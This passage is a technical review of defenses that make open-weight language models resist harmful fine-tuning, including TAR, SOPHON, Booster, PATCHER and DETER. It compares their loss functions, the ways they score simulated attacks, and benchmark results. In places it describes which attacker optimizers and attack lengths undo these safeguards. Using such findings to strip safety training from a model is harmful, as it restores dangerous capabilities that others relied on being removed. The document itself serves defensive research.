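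The defense lowered accuracy on the original task only slightly, from 99.6 to 96.2 percent. After 20 epochs (passes through the attacker's data) on CIFAR-10, the protected classifier reached 15.2 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for the unprotected classifier and 62.7 percent for the same network trained from random weights. The pattern held for four other restricted datasets, where accuracy after fine-tuning was between 8.8 and 19.6 percent, and for four other network designs, where it was at most 18.0 percent. The defense also worked on a diffusion model that was protected against learning to generate faces. Its error on faces was 0.705 after 20 epochs, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

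These figures come from attackers who used Momentum, one of several optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights). The results vary considerably with the optimizer. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. For the last column, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned for another 30 epochs with the three optimizers whose accuracy was still rising.

| Attacker's optimizer | From random weights, 20 epochs | Unprotected model, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
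|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2 | 85.0 | 10.6 | not run |
| Nesterov | 62.6 | 84.9 | 10.4 | not run |
| Adagrad | 64.2 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 49.8 |
| Adadelta | 64.4 | 87.3 | 56.4 | 78.8 |
| Adam | 63.5 | 89.9 | 50.2 | 75.6 |

Adam and Adadelta adapt the step size for each weight separately. Deng and colleagues estimate that an attacker using either one ended up 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, after about ten times as much training. Since their standard is training from scratch, they count this as a partial success for the attacker. The result with Adam is more troubling because the defense had trained against simulated attackers that always used it. Adagrad's results varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some runs recovered the task and others did not.

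Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the outputs have become random, because a uniform output and a confident but constant one can score equally low. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the protected model scored exactly 19.6 percent at every checkpoint from the first epoch to the twentieth, which suggests that it gave the same answer for every picture. In the tests with the lowest learning rate, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 1.0 and 1.4 percent, far below the 10 percent that a model ignoring the pictures would get. A model must still contain information about the right answer to be wrong that reliably. Inverse cross-entropy allows this, while a uniform output would rule it out. Deng and colleagues count these low scores as resistance, but they look more like the flipped labels that MLAC's calibration was meant to prevent.

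### Which part of the method matters

Tamirisa and colleagues tested versions of both ideas on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without a simulated attack. SOPHON-AR, their version of SOPHON for text, uses inverse cross-entropy. They also built two baselines that don't simulate an attack. Max Entropy raises the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set while training normally on the retain set. Min Posterior also trains normally on the retain set, but uses inverse cross-entropy on the forget set and ignores tokens whose probability is already below 1/V.

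The table shows the biosecurity results in percent. The TAR row omits the initial safeguard so that none of the four methods starts with a separate unlearning step.

| Method | Loss on the blocked subject | Simulated attack | General accuracy | Blocked subject before attack | Blocked subject after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | none | no | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Min Posterior | Inverse cross-entropy | no | 65.6 | 50.4 | 66.0 |
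| SOPHON-AR | Inverse cross-entropy | yes | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| Max Entropy | Entropy | no | 65.0 | 33.2 | 65.8 |
| TAR without its initial safeguard | Entropy | yes | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |

Max Entropy cuts biosecurity accuracy by more than half and lowers general accuracy by about two points, but fine-tuning then restores nearly all of the lost biosecurity accuracy. When training also includes a simulated attack, the released model still scores 47.3 percent on biosecurity, and fine-tuning lowers that to 35.5 percent. Both versions train on entropy, but after the attack the one trained with the simulated attack scores 30 points lower.

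Max Entropy also failed to withstand the attack in cybersecurity, where accuracy rose from 28.7 percent before the attack to 41.7 percent after it, compared with 46.4 percent for the undefended model. In chemical security, the method failed even before any attack, with accuracy at 50.0 percent, compared with 47.8 percent for the undefended model. Raising the entropy on passages of chemistry text evidently did not carry over to multiple-choice questions about chemistry.

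The logit gradient helps explain why random outputs at release give so little protection. When the output is uniform, the gradient of the defender's entropy loss is zero, but the gradient of the attacker's cross-entropy loss is large. At the correct token's logit, the attacker's gradient is 1/V − 1, where V is the vocabulary size. For Llama-3 this is almost exactly −1, close to the largest magnitude it can have. Any resistance, including the plateau that TAR produces, has to come from the outputs changing little as the attacker updates the weights, and a loss computed only on the released model doesn't reward that.

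SOPHON-AR shows that simulating an attack is not sufficient either. General accuracy was 27.2 percent in the biosecurity version and lower in the other two, so the model had lost nearly all its abilities, even though Tamirisa and colleagues report tuning it heavily. Its low scores on the blocked subject are therefore not evidence that the defense worked.

The loss alone doesn't explain the collapse. SOPHON-AR also differs from TAR in its alternating updates, and Tamirisa and colleagues adapted inverse cross-entropy rather than the uniform-output loss, which is closer to their own. Min Posterior, with nearly the same loss and no simulated attack, kept its general accuracy. The collapse must therefore come from combining inverse cross-entropy with the inner loop and the alternating updates, and these experiments can't separate the effects of the last two. Whether SOPHON's KL(u ‖ p) would work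 in a language model is still unknown.

### Random outputs during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also compare several losses, but their defense is very different. It suppresses a subject during pretraining, when the model first learns from its main body of text, and does not simulate an attack. They use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first remove the most medical documents, which make up 20 percent of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they take one step against medical documents from the removed portion.

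They measure resistance by how much medical text an attacker needs for fine-tuning before the model predicts medical articles as well as a model pretrained on all the data. They divide this amount by the amount needed for a model whose only defense was data filtering, so a value of 1 means that suppression added no resistance beyond filtering. They also track the general loss (cross-entropy on ordinary text), because stronger suppression usually makes the model worse at everything.

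Glarou and Jaggi compared seven losses for the suppression step, in a model with 113 million weights:

- gradient ascent on cross-entropy
- gradient ascent that stops once a token's probability falls below 1/V, much like the clamp in MLAC-AR
- maximum entropy, in the form log V − H
- local entropy, which pulls only the 5,000 largest logits toward the average logit
- a target distribution in which only the observed token's probability changes, to 1/V
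- the predictions of an early checkpoint of the same model, used as a teacher
- the predictions of a smaller model, also used as a teacher

Plain gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between resistance and general loss. The early-checkpoint teacher seems to have done better than maximum entropy or local entropy. Glarou and Jaggi took only the best performers, gradient ascent and the early-checkpoint teacher, on to a model with 224 million weights. They publish the rest of the comparison as a plot, without figures for the two entropy losses.

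The strength of the defense depends on which teacher the model is trained to copy. With a checkpoint saved after 5 percent of pretraining, the attacker needed 1.42 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. With an untrained checkpoint, the factor was 1.04, at a similar general loss. An untrained network's predictions are uninformative, much like a uniform distribution, whereas an early checkpoint has already learned how common each word is and which words tend to follow each other. Copying the early checkpoint replaces medical knowledge with generic guesses that ordinary pretraining also produces, so suppression conflicts less with pretraining. Gradient ascent on whole documents reached a factor of 1.93 at about the same general loss, but the comparison is inexact because the teacher was applied only to selected medical tokens.

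Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ascent works well here because it doesn't specify what the model should predict in place of the medical text, and the ordinary training steps in between teach it that. This would also explain why ascent didn't ruin their models as it ruined finished models in the unlearning experiments of Zhang and colleagues. A finished model under ascent has only a retain loss to protect it, while a model in pretraining gets 50 ordinary training steps for every ascent step.

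The evidence against entropy is weak, however. Glarou and Jaggi tested maximum entropy and local entropy at only one suppression strength each, compared with four for gradient ascent and two for the teachers, so they may have missed a strength that gives the entropy losses a better trade-off. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning seed in a small model. The resistance is also modest in absolute terms. Even in their largest model, with about a billion weights, where ascent raised the factor to 20, the attacker needed only 2.09 million tokens of medical text, about 0.01 percent of the amount used in pretraining.

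Glarou and Jaggi compute every loss at the model's current weights, as Max Entropy does, whereas TAR simulates an attack. On Llama-3, the simulated attack was the difference that mattered most. Their ranking therefore applies to suppression without a simulated attack, and they leave a comparison with TAR to future work.

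## At which points of the simulated attack should the defender measure its loss?

A simulated attack of K steps produces K attacked models, one after each step, and the defender can score any of them. A real attacker can stop at any step, or save copies during training and keep the one that serves them best. They can also train for far longer than the simulation did. A scoring rule should therefore reward a harmful loss that stays high at every step, and the effect should last beyond the simulated steps.

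### Four scoring rules

Let ℓ_k be the attacked model's cross-entropy on harmful text after k steps, with ℓ_0 for the released weights. The defender wants these values to be high. Four rules turn them into a single score:

```
endpoint only:     maximize   ℓ_K
mean over steps:   maximize   (1/K) · (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_K)
worst step:        maximize   min( ℓ_1, ℓ_2, …, ℓ_K )
drop in loss:      minimize   ℓ_0 − ℓ_K
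```

The same rules work for other quantities, such as entropy or the preference for refusals. When K is 1, the endpoint, the mean and the worst step are the same.

Measuring the loss only at the endpoint takes the least compute of the first three options, since the defender computes one gradient after the attack ends. But the model may be harmful halfway through the attack without affecting the loss.

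MLAC averages the loss over all steps of the simulated attack. An extra nat of loss counts the same at every step, so the defender gains as much from raising a loss that is already high as from raising one that is dangerously low.

Measuring at the worst step, the one with the lowest loss, matches an attacker who saves every checkpoint and keeps the best. Only that step contributes a gradient, so the defender works on the weakest step until another becomes weaker. The update is noisier because it depends on a single checkpoint, and the defender has to run K steps of fine-tuning to learn from only one. None of the defenses described so far uses this rule.

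The drop in harmful loss measures the attacker's progress during fine-tuning, whatever the loss was at the start. A defender who minimizes the drop is trying to keep that progress small.

### How an early spike can satisfy an average

Suppose the defender measures the harmful loss at five checkpoints, starting just after the attack begins. With defense A, the loss is 60, 8, 2, 1.5 and 1.5 nats. With defense B, it is 11 nats at every checkpoint. A loss of 1.5 nats offers no protection, since it is close to the 1.58 that Huang and colleagues measured on harmful answers in Llama-2-7B before any safety training. An attacker therefore gets past defense A after a few steps but has made no progress against defense B by the last checkpoint.

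The table shows scores for both defenses and for two others that expose weaknesses in the remaining rules. The clamped mean uses MLAC-AR's ceiling of 11.76 nats. The drop is measured from the first checkpoint to the last, and a lower drop is better.

| Defense | Harmful loss at the five checkpoints | Endpoint | Mean | Clamped mean | Minimum | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 8, 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 14.6 | 4.95 | 1.5 | 58.5 |
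| B | 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| C | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| D | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 11 | 11 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | −9.5 |

The plain mean is the only rule under which A beats B. The first checkpoint contributes 12 of the 14.6 nats in A's score. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a large enough spike at one step can make up for any number of steps at which the model is fully harmful.

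Clamping corrects the ranking of A and B, but the average can still be high when the loss is low for much of the attack. For example, a defense with losses of 11.76, 11.76, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 has a clamped mean of 5.6. This beats a defense that holds the loss at 5 throughout, although the attacker reaches a much lower loss against the first. This matters in practice because Tamirisa and colleagues observed an early spike even with clamped cross-entropy.

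The drop doesn't distinguish defense B from defense C, where the model is harmful from the start and the attacker has nothing to gain. The endpoint doesn't distinguish B from D, where an attacker who stops at any of the first four checkpoints gets a harmful model. The drop also gives D the best score. Only the minimum ranks B clearly above the other three defenses. The clamped mean also ranks B first, and would continue to as long as the other defenses' spikes are short.

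### How TAR scores many points of one attack

TAR averages the defender's loss over a subset of the steps in one 64-step attack, treating each of those steps as the end of a separate attack. Running sixteen separate attacks that stop after 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps would take 544 steps of fine-tuning. Measuring the loss at every fourth step of a single attack covers the same sixteen stopping points in 64 steps, provided the separate attacks would have used the same data in the same order. This saves 360,000 fine-tuning steps over the 750 outer steps.

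Each scored point still needs its own gradient. For a model of this size, the intermediate results for all the points would not fit in memory at once, so the defender computes the gradients one at a time and adds each to a running total.

The defender uses the same batch of text at every scored point of an attack, so any change in the score comes from the change in the weights. With a new batch at each point, the score would also change because some passages are harder to predict than others. The batch comes from the 20 percent of the blocked text that Tamirisa and colleagues keep away from the simulated attacker. They followed earlier work on meta-learning (training a model so that it responds to later training in a desired way), in which performance suffered when the batches were not properly separate.

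The sixteen models from one attack share a learning rate and a sequence of training examples, so they give the defender less information than sixteen independent attacks would. Most of the variety in attacks has to come from changing the attacker between outer steps. For biosecurity, the defender draws from six simulated attackers, one for each combination of three kinds of training data and two learning rates.

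The route of the attack matters as well as the points along it. In the two-phase attack, one of the three kinds, the attacker trains on harmless text before switching to the blocked subject. The switch comes at a random step, on average two thirds of the way through the 64 steps. Most of the scored points therefore usually fall before the harmful training begins, and the defender practices keeping the outputs random in a model that harmless training has already moved away from the released weights. Tamirisa and colleagues added the two-phase attack after it had broken earlier versions of TAR. Including it lowered the average post-attack accuracy over all 26 test attacks from 44.9 to 35.2 percent. For the two test attacks of the same type, which ran for 500 steps, accuracy fell from 58.7 to 29.7 percent.

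### Booster and the drop in harmful loss

Booster minimizes the drop over a single simulated step. With f for the loss on refusals and h for the cross-entropy on harmful answers, its objective is

```
min over w:   f(w) + λ · [ h(w) − h( w − α · g / ‖g‖ ) ],    where g = ∇h(w)
```

Here w stands for the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The simulated attacker moves the weights against the harmful gradient g, as fine-tuning would. Dividing g by its length ‖g‖ makes every simulated step the same length α, however steep the loss is. In most experiments, Huang and colleagues set λ to 5 and α to 0.1.

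For a short step, the penalty has a simple meaning. Moving a distance α directly downhill lowers the loss by roughly the distance times the slope:

```
h(w) − h( w − α · g / ‖g‖ )  ≈  α · ‖g‖
```

Booster therefore makes the harmful loss flatter around the released weights and leaves safety at release to the refusal loss f.

Huang and colleagues first maximized the harmful cross-entropy after the simulated step, but the loss exploded and the model ended up repeating a single word in response to any prompt. They then switched to minimizing the drop in harmful loss across the step. This is more stable because raising the loss by the same amount before and after the step leaves the drop unchanged.

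Measurements during training show that Booster's penalty depends little on the level of the harmful loss. Ordinary refusal training raised that loss from 1.58 to 3.92 nats, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. Both models learned to refuse about equally well on the defender's training data. When an attacker then fine-tuned them on data that was 10 percent harmful, the ordinary model's harmful loss started higher but fell steeply, and after 2,000 steps it was well below Booster's. Huang and colleagues call Booster's low starting loss a strange phenomenon and conjecture that flattening the harmful loss changes how refusal training affects it.

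In Huang and colleagues' main test, a customer uploads 1,000 training examples, some of them harmful and the rest from a sentiment-classification task. The company fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on them for 20 passes, or 2,000 steps. The researchers then give the model 1,000 unseen harmful instructions, and a separate moderation model judges whether each answer is safe. The table shows the percentage judged unsafe.

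| Harmful share of the customer's data | Ordinary refusal training | Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 percent | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 percent | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| 15 percent | 49.3 | 14.2 |
| 20 percent | 61.7 | 25.5 |

Accuracy on the customer's task, sentiment classification, averaged 93.0 percent with Booster, compared with 90.4 percent after ordinary refusal training. With 10 percent harmful data, Booster cut the share of unsafe answers from 64.3 to 11.2 percent in Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 percent in Qwen2-7B. It helped much less when the customer's task was to follow general instructions, where the share fell only from 40.7 to 36.7 percent.

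Booster's protection weakened as the attack grew. Huang and colleagues kept the harmful share of the data at 10 percent and varied the number of examples. More examples also meant more training steps, because the model always made 20 passes over the data. With Booster, 3.8 percent of answers were unsafe after 500 examples and 50.9 percent after 2,500. With ordinary refusal training, the figures were 13.6 and 75.3 percent. A penalty on the slope at the released weights would be expected to weaken in this way, since a longer attack moves the model further from the region that the defender flattened.

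### What happened when others tested Booster

The original experiments used LoRA, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. An attacker with the released weights can train all of them. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced PATCHER, tested Booster against such an attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. On three sets of harmful requests, the Booster model gave fully harmful answers to 57.4, 43.4 and 63.9 percent. For a model with ordinary refusal training, the figures were 56.0, 38.8 and 58.6 percent, so Booster offered no visible protection.

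This test comes from the PATCHER paper, which compares its own method with competitors, and some of the baselines may have suited the small model badly. TAR scored 91.2 percent on the first set, far worse than ordinary refusal training. But other groups have reached similar conclusions. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses, including Booster, and every defended model was more harmful after continued fine-tuning than at release. *TamperBench* concludes that current defenses of this kind largely fail when the attacker searches over training settings.

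Huang and colleagues' own tests show that Booster is also sensitive to its settings. Without the simulated step, 31.8 percent of answers were unsafe. A step length of 0.01 lowered this to 4.7 percent and a length of 0.1 to 8.3 percent, but a length of 0.5 raised it to 72.4 percent. Setting λ to 100 raised it to 77.2 percent. The simulation needs little data, however. With 50 harmful examples, 5.1 percent of answers were unsafe, compared with 4.0 percent with 5,000 examples and 54.0 percent with 20.

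Because long steps fail, a defender who wants to measure its loss further along the attack has to take many small steps rather than one large one. Huang and colleagues suggest that a large step no longer resembles real fine-tuning, in which the attacker recomputes the gradient after every small move. A long step may also bring back the problem of unlimited ascent, because it can overshoot and raise the harmful loss, and the defender's penalty then keeps falling as the overshoot grows.

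### How far the simulation should run

Tamirisa and colleagues trained four versions of TAR for biosecurity, with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. They then fine-tuned each version for 1,000 steps on biosecurity text not used in training. All four produced a loss plateau that lasted well beyond the simulated steps, and longer simulated attacks produced higher and longer plateaus. When they repeated the attack on the 64-step version with different orderings of the data, the plateau held consistently for 500 steps, nearly eight times the length of the simulation, but results varied between orderings after that.

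This is the best evidence that the position of the scored points matters, but it doesn't show which scoring rule is best. A longer simulation has a later endpoint and more points in the average. Either change could explain the improvement, because Tamirisa and colleagues didn't score the endpoint alone or compare different subsets of points in attacks of the same length. They published the comparison as a plot of the loss under one kind of attack, without post-attack accuracy for each version.

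The direction of the result is unusual for meta-learning, which researchers normally use to prepare a model to learn a new task in as few steps as possible, whereas a defender wants learning to stay slow for as many steps as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that a defender can increase robustness by using more computing power. They settled on 64 steps as a compromise, because doubling the length of the attack doubles the computation needed to simulate it.

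### PATCHER scores the end of a longer attack

PATCHER avoids much of this cost by scoring only two points, the current weights and the end of a 300-step attack. The difference between the attacked weights and the weights at the start of the attack is the attack vector, δ. The defender then minimizes

```
L_def(θ) = a · CE(θ + δ; safe answers) + (1 − a) · CE(θ; safe answers)
```

where CE is cross-entropy and a is 0.5 in the main experiments. The first term is the endpoint rule, applied to refusals instead of harmful text. The second keeps the model safe before any attack. With a = 1, which scores the endpoint alone, training could become unstable and leave the model producing incoherent answers.

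Using the same δ for 1,000 consecutive updates reduces computation, but after the first update θ + δ only approximates where an attack on the current weights would end. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defensive updates, or 0.3 attack steps per update, compared with 64 in TAR. On the same hardware, training took 2.25 hours for PATCHER, 2.50 for TAR, 3.32 for Booster and 1.00 for ordinary refusal training.

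PATCHER's developers give a mathematical argument for scoring a late point. The defender wants the gradient of the refusal loss after the real attack, with respect to the released weights. In practice, they use the gradient at the end of the simulated attack. For attacks by plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, on the same data in simulation and reality, the relative error of this substitute satisfies

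```
error ≤ η · [ M_att · T_real + M_def · G · (T_real − T_sim) ] + smaller terms
```

T_real and T_sim are the numbers of steps in the real and the simulated attack, with T_sim no larger than T_real. M_att and M_def limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and the defender's loss can change as the weights change, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one, which favors measuring the defender's loss late in the simulation. The first term comes from the first-order approximation and doesn't depend on the simulation's length.

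The formula is an upper bound, so a smaller value doesn't guarantee a better defense. Real attackers also rarely use the defender's data. The experiments partly agree with the formula. A 50-step simulated attack gave no robust protection, while lengthening the attack to 300 steps improved protection quickly, after which the gains diminished. PATCHER suggests that simulated and real attacks diverge when they use different data, so a very long simulated attack may end at a point the real attacker never reaches.

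Reusing the attack vector for too long also weakens the defense. On one test set, the attacked model gave fully harmful answers to 8.8 percent of requests when the defender refreshed δ every 200 updates, 11.0 percent when it did so every 500, and 18.2 percent when it did so every 1,000. Even the highest rate is far below the 56.0 percent for ordinary refusal training.

PATCHER measures its loss only at the start and end of the simulated attack, which would be a problem if refusals failed in the middle and recovered by the end. The training curves show no sign of this. As the defense training went on, the refusal loss rose more slowly during simulated attacks than it did after ordinary refusal training. Scoring only the endpoint may be less risky for refusals than for harmful cross-entropy, since an attacker who trains steadily on harmful answers has little reason to make the model refuse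 again later.

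## Why does maximizing entropy flatten the attacker's loss when maximizing cross-entropy does not?

Tamirisa and colleagues ran TAR for 750 outer steps with clamped cross-entropy and again with entropy, and plotted the defender's loss along the 64 steps of the simulated attack at different stages of training. With cross-entropy, the defender learned to raise the attacker's loss only at the start of the attack (the first few steps according to the paper's main text, the first step alone according to an appendix), and the attacker soon brought it down again. With entropy, the attacked model's outputs were eventually close to random at all 64 steps. Mantas Mazeika, presenting the work in October 2024, said the outer loop was also more stable with entropy.

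The comparison is limited to one run of each loss, with smoothed curves. Each plot also tracks the quantity the defender was training on, which is cross-entropy in one and entropy in the other. High entropy doesn't guarantee high cross-entropy, so the entropy plot alone doesn't prove that the attacker's loss stayed high. Tamirisa and colleagues provide better evidence from a separate 1,000-step test attack, in which they measured the attacker's cross-entropy directly.

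### What the clamp rules out

The clamp limits each step's contribution to 11.76 nats, so an unlimited spike at one step can't be the whole explanation. Once the loss at the first step reaches that limit, its gradient is zero, and any further improvement has to come from later steps. The defender didn't find that improvement in 750 outer steps.

The clamp may still allow spikes in the loss. Tamirisa and colleagues don't specify whether the ceiling applies to each token or to the batch average. If it applies to the average, a batch reaches the ceiling when a tenth of its tokens have a loss of 118 nats, even if the model predicts all the others perfectly. The high loss would then be concentrated in a few tokens instead of a few steps.

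Tamirisa and colleagues chose entropy because they wanted to flatten the attacker's loss at a high value instead of only raising its starting point, and they expected high entropy to stop the cross-entropy from falling. Their reasoning describes what the entropy loss achieved, but it doesn't explain why cross-entropy failed, since clamped cross-entropy also rewards a high loss at every scored step. The explanations below are inferences from the two formulas and from other research on language models. Tamirisa and colleagues neither propose nor test them.

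### Where each loss pushes hardest

Suppose the attacker has nearly succeeded. The attacked model gives the correct token a probability of 1 − ε and spreads the remaining ε evenly over the other V − 1 tokens. The gradients from the earlier sections then give the push on the correct token's logit:

```
raising cross-entropy:   ε
raising entropy:         ε · (1 − ε) · log( (1 − ε)(V − 1) / ε )
```

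For small ε, the second expression is close to ε · log(V/ε). The table uses Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and gives the largest push each defender applies to any logit. In every row, the model spreads the rest of its probability evenly.

| Output of the attacked model | Attacker's cross-entropy | Entropy | Push from clamped cross-entropy | Push from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on the correct token | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
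| 0.9 on the correct token | 0.11 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 on the correct token | 0.69 | 6.57 | 0.50 | 2.94 |
| 0.1 on the correct token | 2.30 | 10.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 on the correct token | 4.61 | 11.70 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Uniform | 11.76 | 11.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 on a wrong token | 14.06 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.26 |

Maximizing cross-entropy pushes hardest where the attacker is still doing badly, up to the loss ceiling, and hardly at all where the attacker has nearly succeeded. Maximizing entropy does the opposite, and when the correct token has a probability of 0.9, its push is about 13 times as large as the push from cross-entropy.

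This could produce the pattern that Tamirisa and colleagues observed. Late in the simulated attack, the model predicts many tokens well, and those tokens give a cross-entropy defender little gradient. The gradient is larger at the early steps, where the attacker's loss is still high, so the defender keeps raising the loss there until it reaches the ceiling.

The factor of 13 assumes an even spread, which is unrealistic. A language model that is 90 percent sure of a token usually divides the rest among a few plausible alternatives. With ten equally likely alternatives, the push from entropy is only 4 times as large. The size of the gradient also matters less than it seems, because TAR's outer loop uses a variant of AdamW, an optimizer that rescales gradients before applying them. How the gradient divides between steps, between tokens, and between the tamper-resistance loss and the retain loss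 can still matter.

Weak gradients are also unlikely to explain the whole failure of cross-entropy. An unprotected model has a harmful loss of about 1.5 nats, so it is far from certain of the correct tokens. At that loss, the average push on the correct token could be as high as 0.78. A cross-entropy defender therefore still gets a substantial signal from the late steps, although it gets little from the easy tokens.

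### Confident wrong answers are easy to undo

The last row of the table shows a confidently wrong output, which satisfies the clamp without being random. Useful knowledge can survive in how the model distributes the rest of its probability.

For example, take a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, for a cross-entropy of 1.20 nats. The defender then trains it to put 99.997 percent of its probability on one meaningless token wherever the blocked subject comes up. The probabilities of all the other tokens shrink by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change. The cross-entropy is now 11.76 nats, and the defender's clamped loss can't improve any further. But if the attacker teaches the model to avoid the meaningless token, the cross-entropy drops back to 1.20.

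That lesson is easy to learn because it is the same at every position in the text. At position n, the attacker's gradient at the logits is the prediction p_n minus the truth y_n. Averaged over N positions, this becomes

```
(1/N) · Σ_n (p_n − y_n) = p̄ − f
```

where p̄ is the model's average prediction and f the frequency of each token in the text. In the example, the entry for the meaningless token is almost exactly 1, so every position pushes that logit down and none pushes it up. With a uniform output, the entries are much smaller. If the most common token makes up 5 percent of the text, the largest entry is about 0.05, because each position wants a different token and their demands mostly cancel.

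A confidently wrong output is further from the correct one than a uniform output is, so distance doesn't explain why maximizing entropy flattens the attacker's loss and maximizing cross-entropy doesn't. To turn a uniform output into one with 0.9 probability on the correct token, the attacker has to raise that token's logit by about 14 relative to the others. If the output starts with 0.9 on a wrong token, the attacker also has to lower the wrong token's logit by about 14, but much of the correction is the same at every position.

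Maximizing entropy would never lead a model to put nearly all its probability on the meaningless token, since the entropy of that output is less than 0.001 nats. There is some evidence that maximizing cross-entropy does lead to something similar. When Huang and colleagues maximized harmful cross-entropy in an early version of Booster, their model ended up repeating a single word in response to any prompt. However, they used no clamp, a different model, and only one simulated step. A direct test would be to measure the attacked model's entropy in the clamped cross-entropy run, which Tamirisa and colleagues don't report. Low entropy during the early rise in loss would support this explanation.

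### Random outputs don't make the loss flat by themselves

When the model's output is uniform, the entropy defender's gradient is zero, but the attacker's loss still has a gradient of almost −1 with respect to the correct token's logit. Raising that logit by 5 lowers cross-entropy from 11.76 to 6.76 nats, but lowers entropy only from 11.762 to 11.757.

The flatness must therefore come from how changes to the weights affect the logits. The failure of Max Entropy, which simulates no attack, had already suggested this by showing that random outputs at release don't slow the attacker much. Tamirisa and colleagues got a similar result for random activations when they tested TAR's initial safeguard on its own. This safeguard replaces the model's internal activations on the blocked subject with random directions. It lowered biosecurity accuracy to 27.3 percent, but the attacks raised accuracy back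 to 61.6 percent.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines tamper resistance as the expected number of updates before the attacker's loss reaches a chosen threshold under a specified attack. Specifying the attack includes specifying the optimizer, the step-size rule, and which weights the attacker trains. The attack may also begin with a change to the weights that leaves every output the same, which would be pointless if resistance depended only on the model's outputs.

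A defender could try to slow the attacker by making the gradients on the weights very small, for example by making the activations before the final normalization layer very large. That layer rescales activations to a standard size, so a small change in large ones would hardly affect the logits. But small gradients are a weak defense against AdamW, which most of the attackers in TAR's tests use. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so shrinking all the gradients by a factor of 100 leaves the steps almost unchanged.

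LLMU, one of the ordinary unlearning methods, resisted only the attackers that were sensitive to the scale of the gradient. Two of the 26 attacks on biosecurity used SGD, an optimizer whose steps grow and shrink with the gradient, and they left accuracy at 27 and 30 percent. The other 24 used optimizers that adapt the size of their steps, and they brought accuracy back to between 55 and 72 percent. TAR, by contrast, held accuracy to 24 and 25 percent against the two SGD attackers, and to 25 percent against AdamW on the same data with the same two learning rates.

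AdamW stops making progress only if gradients from different batches point in such different directions that their average is small compared with their typical size, or if the loss surface curves so sharply that each step overshoots. Both would be properties of the region around the attack trajectory, which a defender can shape only by simulating the attack. TAR's first-order approximation leaves out the terms that would directly reward a slow attack, so any flatness must come indirectly, from raising the entropy at many points along many simulated attacks until most nearby weights give random outputs.

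Losses other than entropy can have a similar effect. PATCHER also raised the attacker's harmful loss, but *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* shows this only during the simulated attack and reports no plateau like TAR's.

### The 1,000-step attack

Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity version of TAR for 1,000 steps, more than 15 times the length of the simulated attacks. The attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7 nats, which surprised them, and it didn't fall at all after step 200. Other orderings of the same data gave less consistent results after step 500.

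Tamirisa and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the model's outputs, which stayed close to its maximum for about the first 200 steps, three times as long as the simulated attacks. They say this is expected because TAR trains for it, and they take it as evidence that the outer loop works as intended.

Near-maximum entropy can't explain the remaining 800 steps, which make up most of the plateau. Entropy had fallen below its maximum by then, so the attacked model was no longer in the state the defender had trained for, but the attacker's loss stayed high.

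The outputs during this phase must have been either somewhat informative or confidently wrong. A loss of 7 nats means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.0009, which is more than 100 times its probability under a uniform output but far too low for writing a sensible sentence.

### Token frequencies as a possible floor

A model can do much better than uniform without understanding anything about a text, simply by predicting common tokens more often than rare ones. If it makes the same prediction p at every position, its cross-entropy is

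```
cross-entropy = H(f) + KL(f ‖ p)
```

where f is again the frequency of each token in the text. The best it can do is to set p equal to f, which leaves a loss of H(f), the entropy of the token frequencies. A model can only get below that by using the preceding text.

*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) gives figures for estimating H(f). For a corpus of educational web pages and a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, the number of tokens times H(f) is 10.43 billion bytes. The paper's token counts imply between 8.6 and 10 billion tokens, so H(f) is between 5.8 and 6.7 nats per token. For comparison, small language models that Kim trained on the same kind of text, with 85 million non-embedding weights, reached a loss of about 3.2 nats per word or slightly less.

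The floor of 7 nats in TAR's test attack is just above this range. Llama-3 has a much larger vocabulary, and the attacker trained on biology texts, so the match could be off by a nat or so. Still, it suggests that the attacked model was predicting biology text about as well as a table of token frequencies would. That would be a more general failure than a lack of biosecurity knowledge, because a model that knew only English grammar would have a much lower loss. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that where TAR keeps accuracy on the blocked subject low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects is low too.

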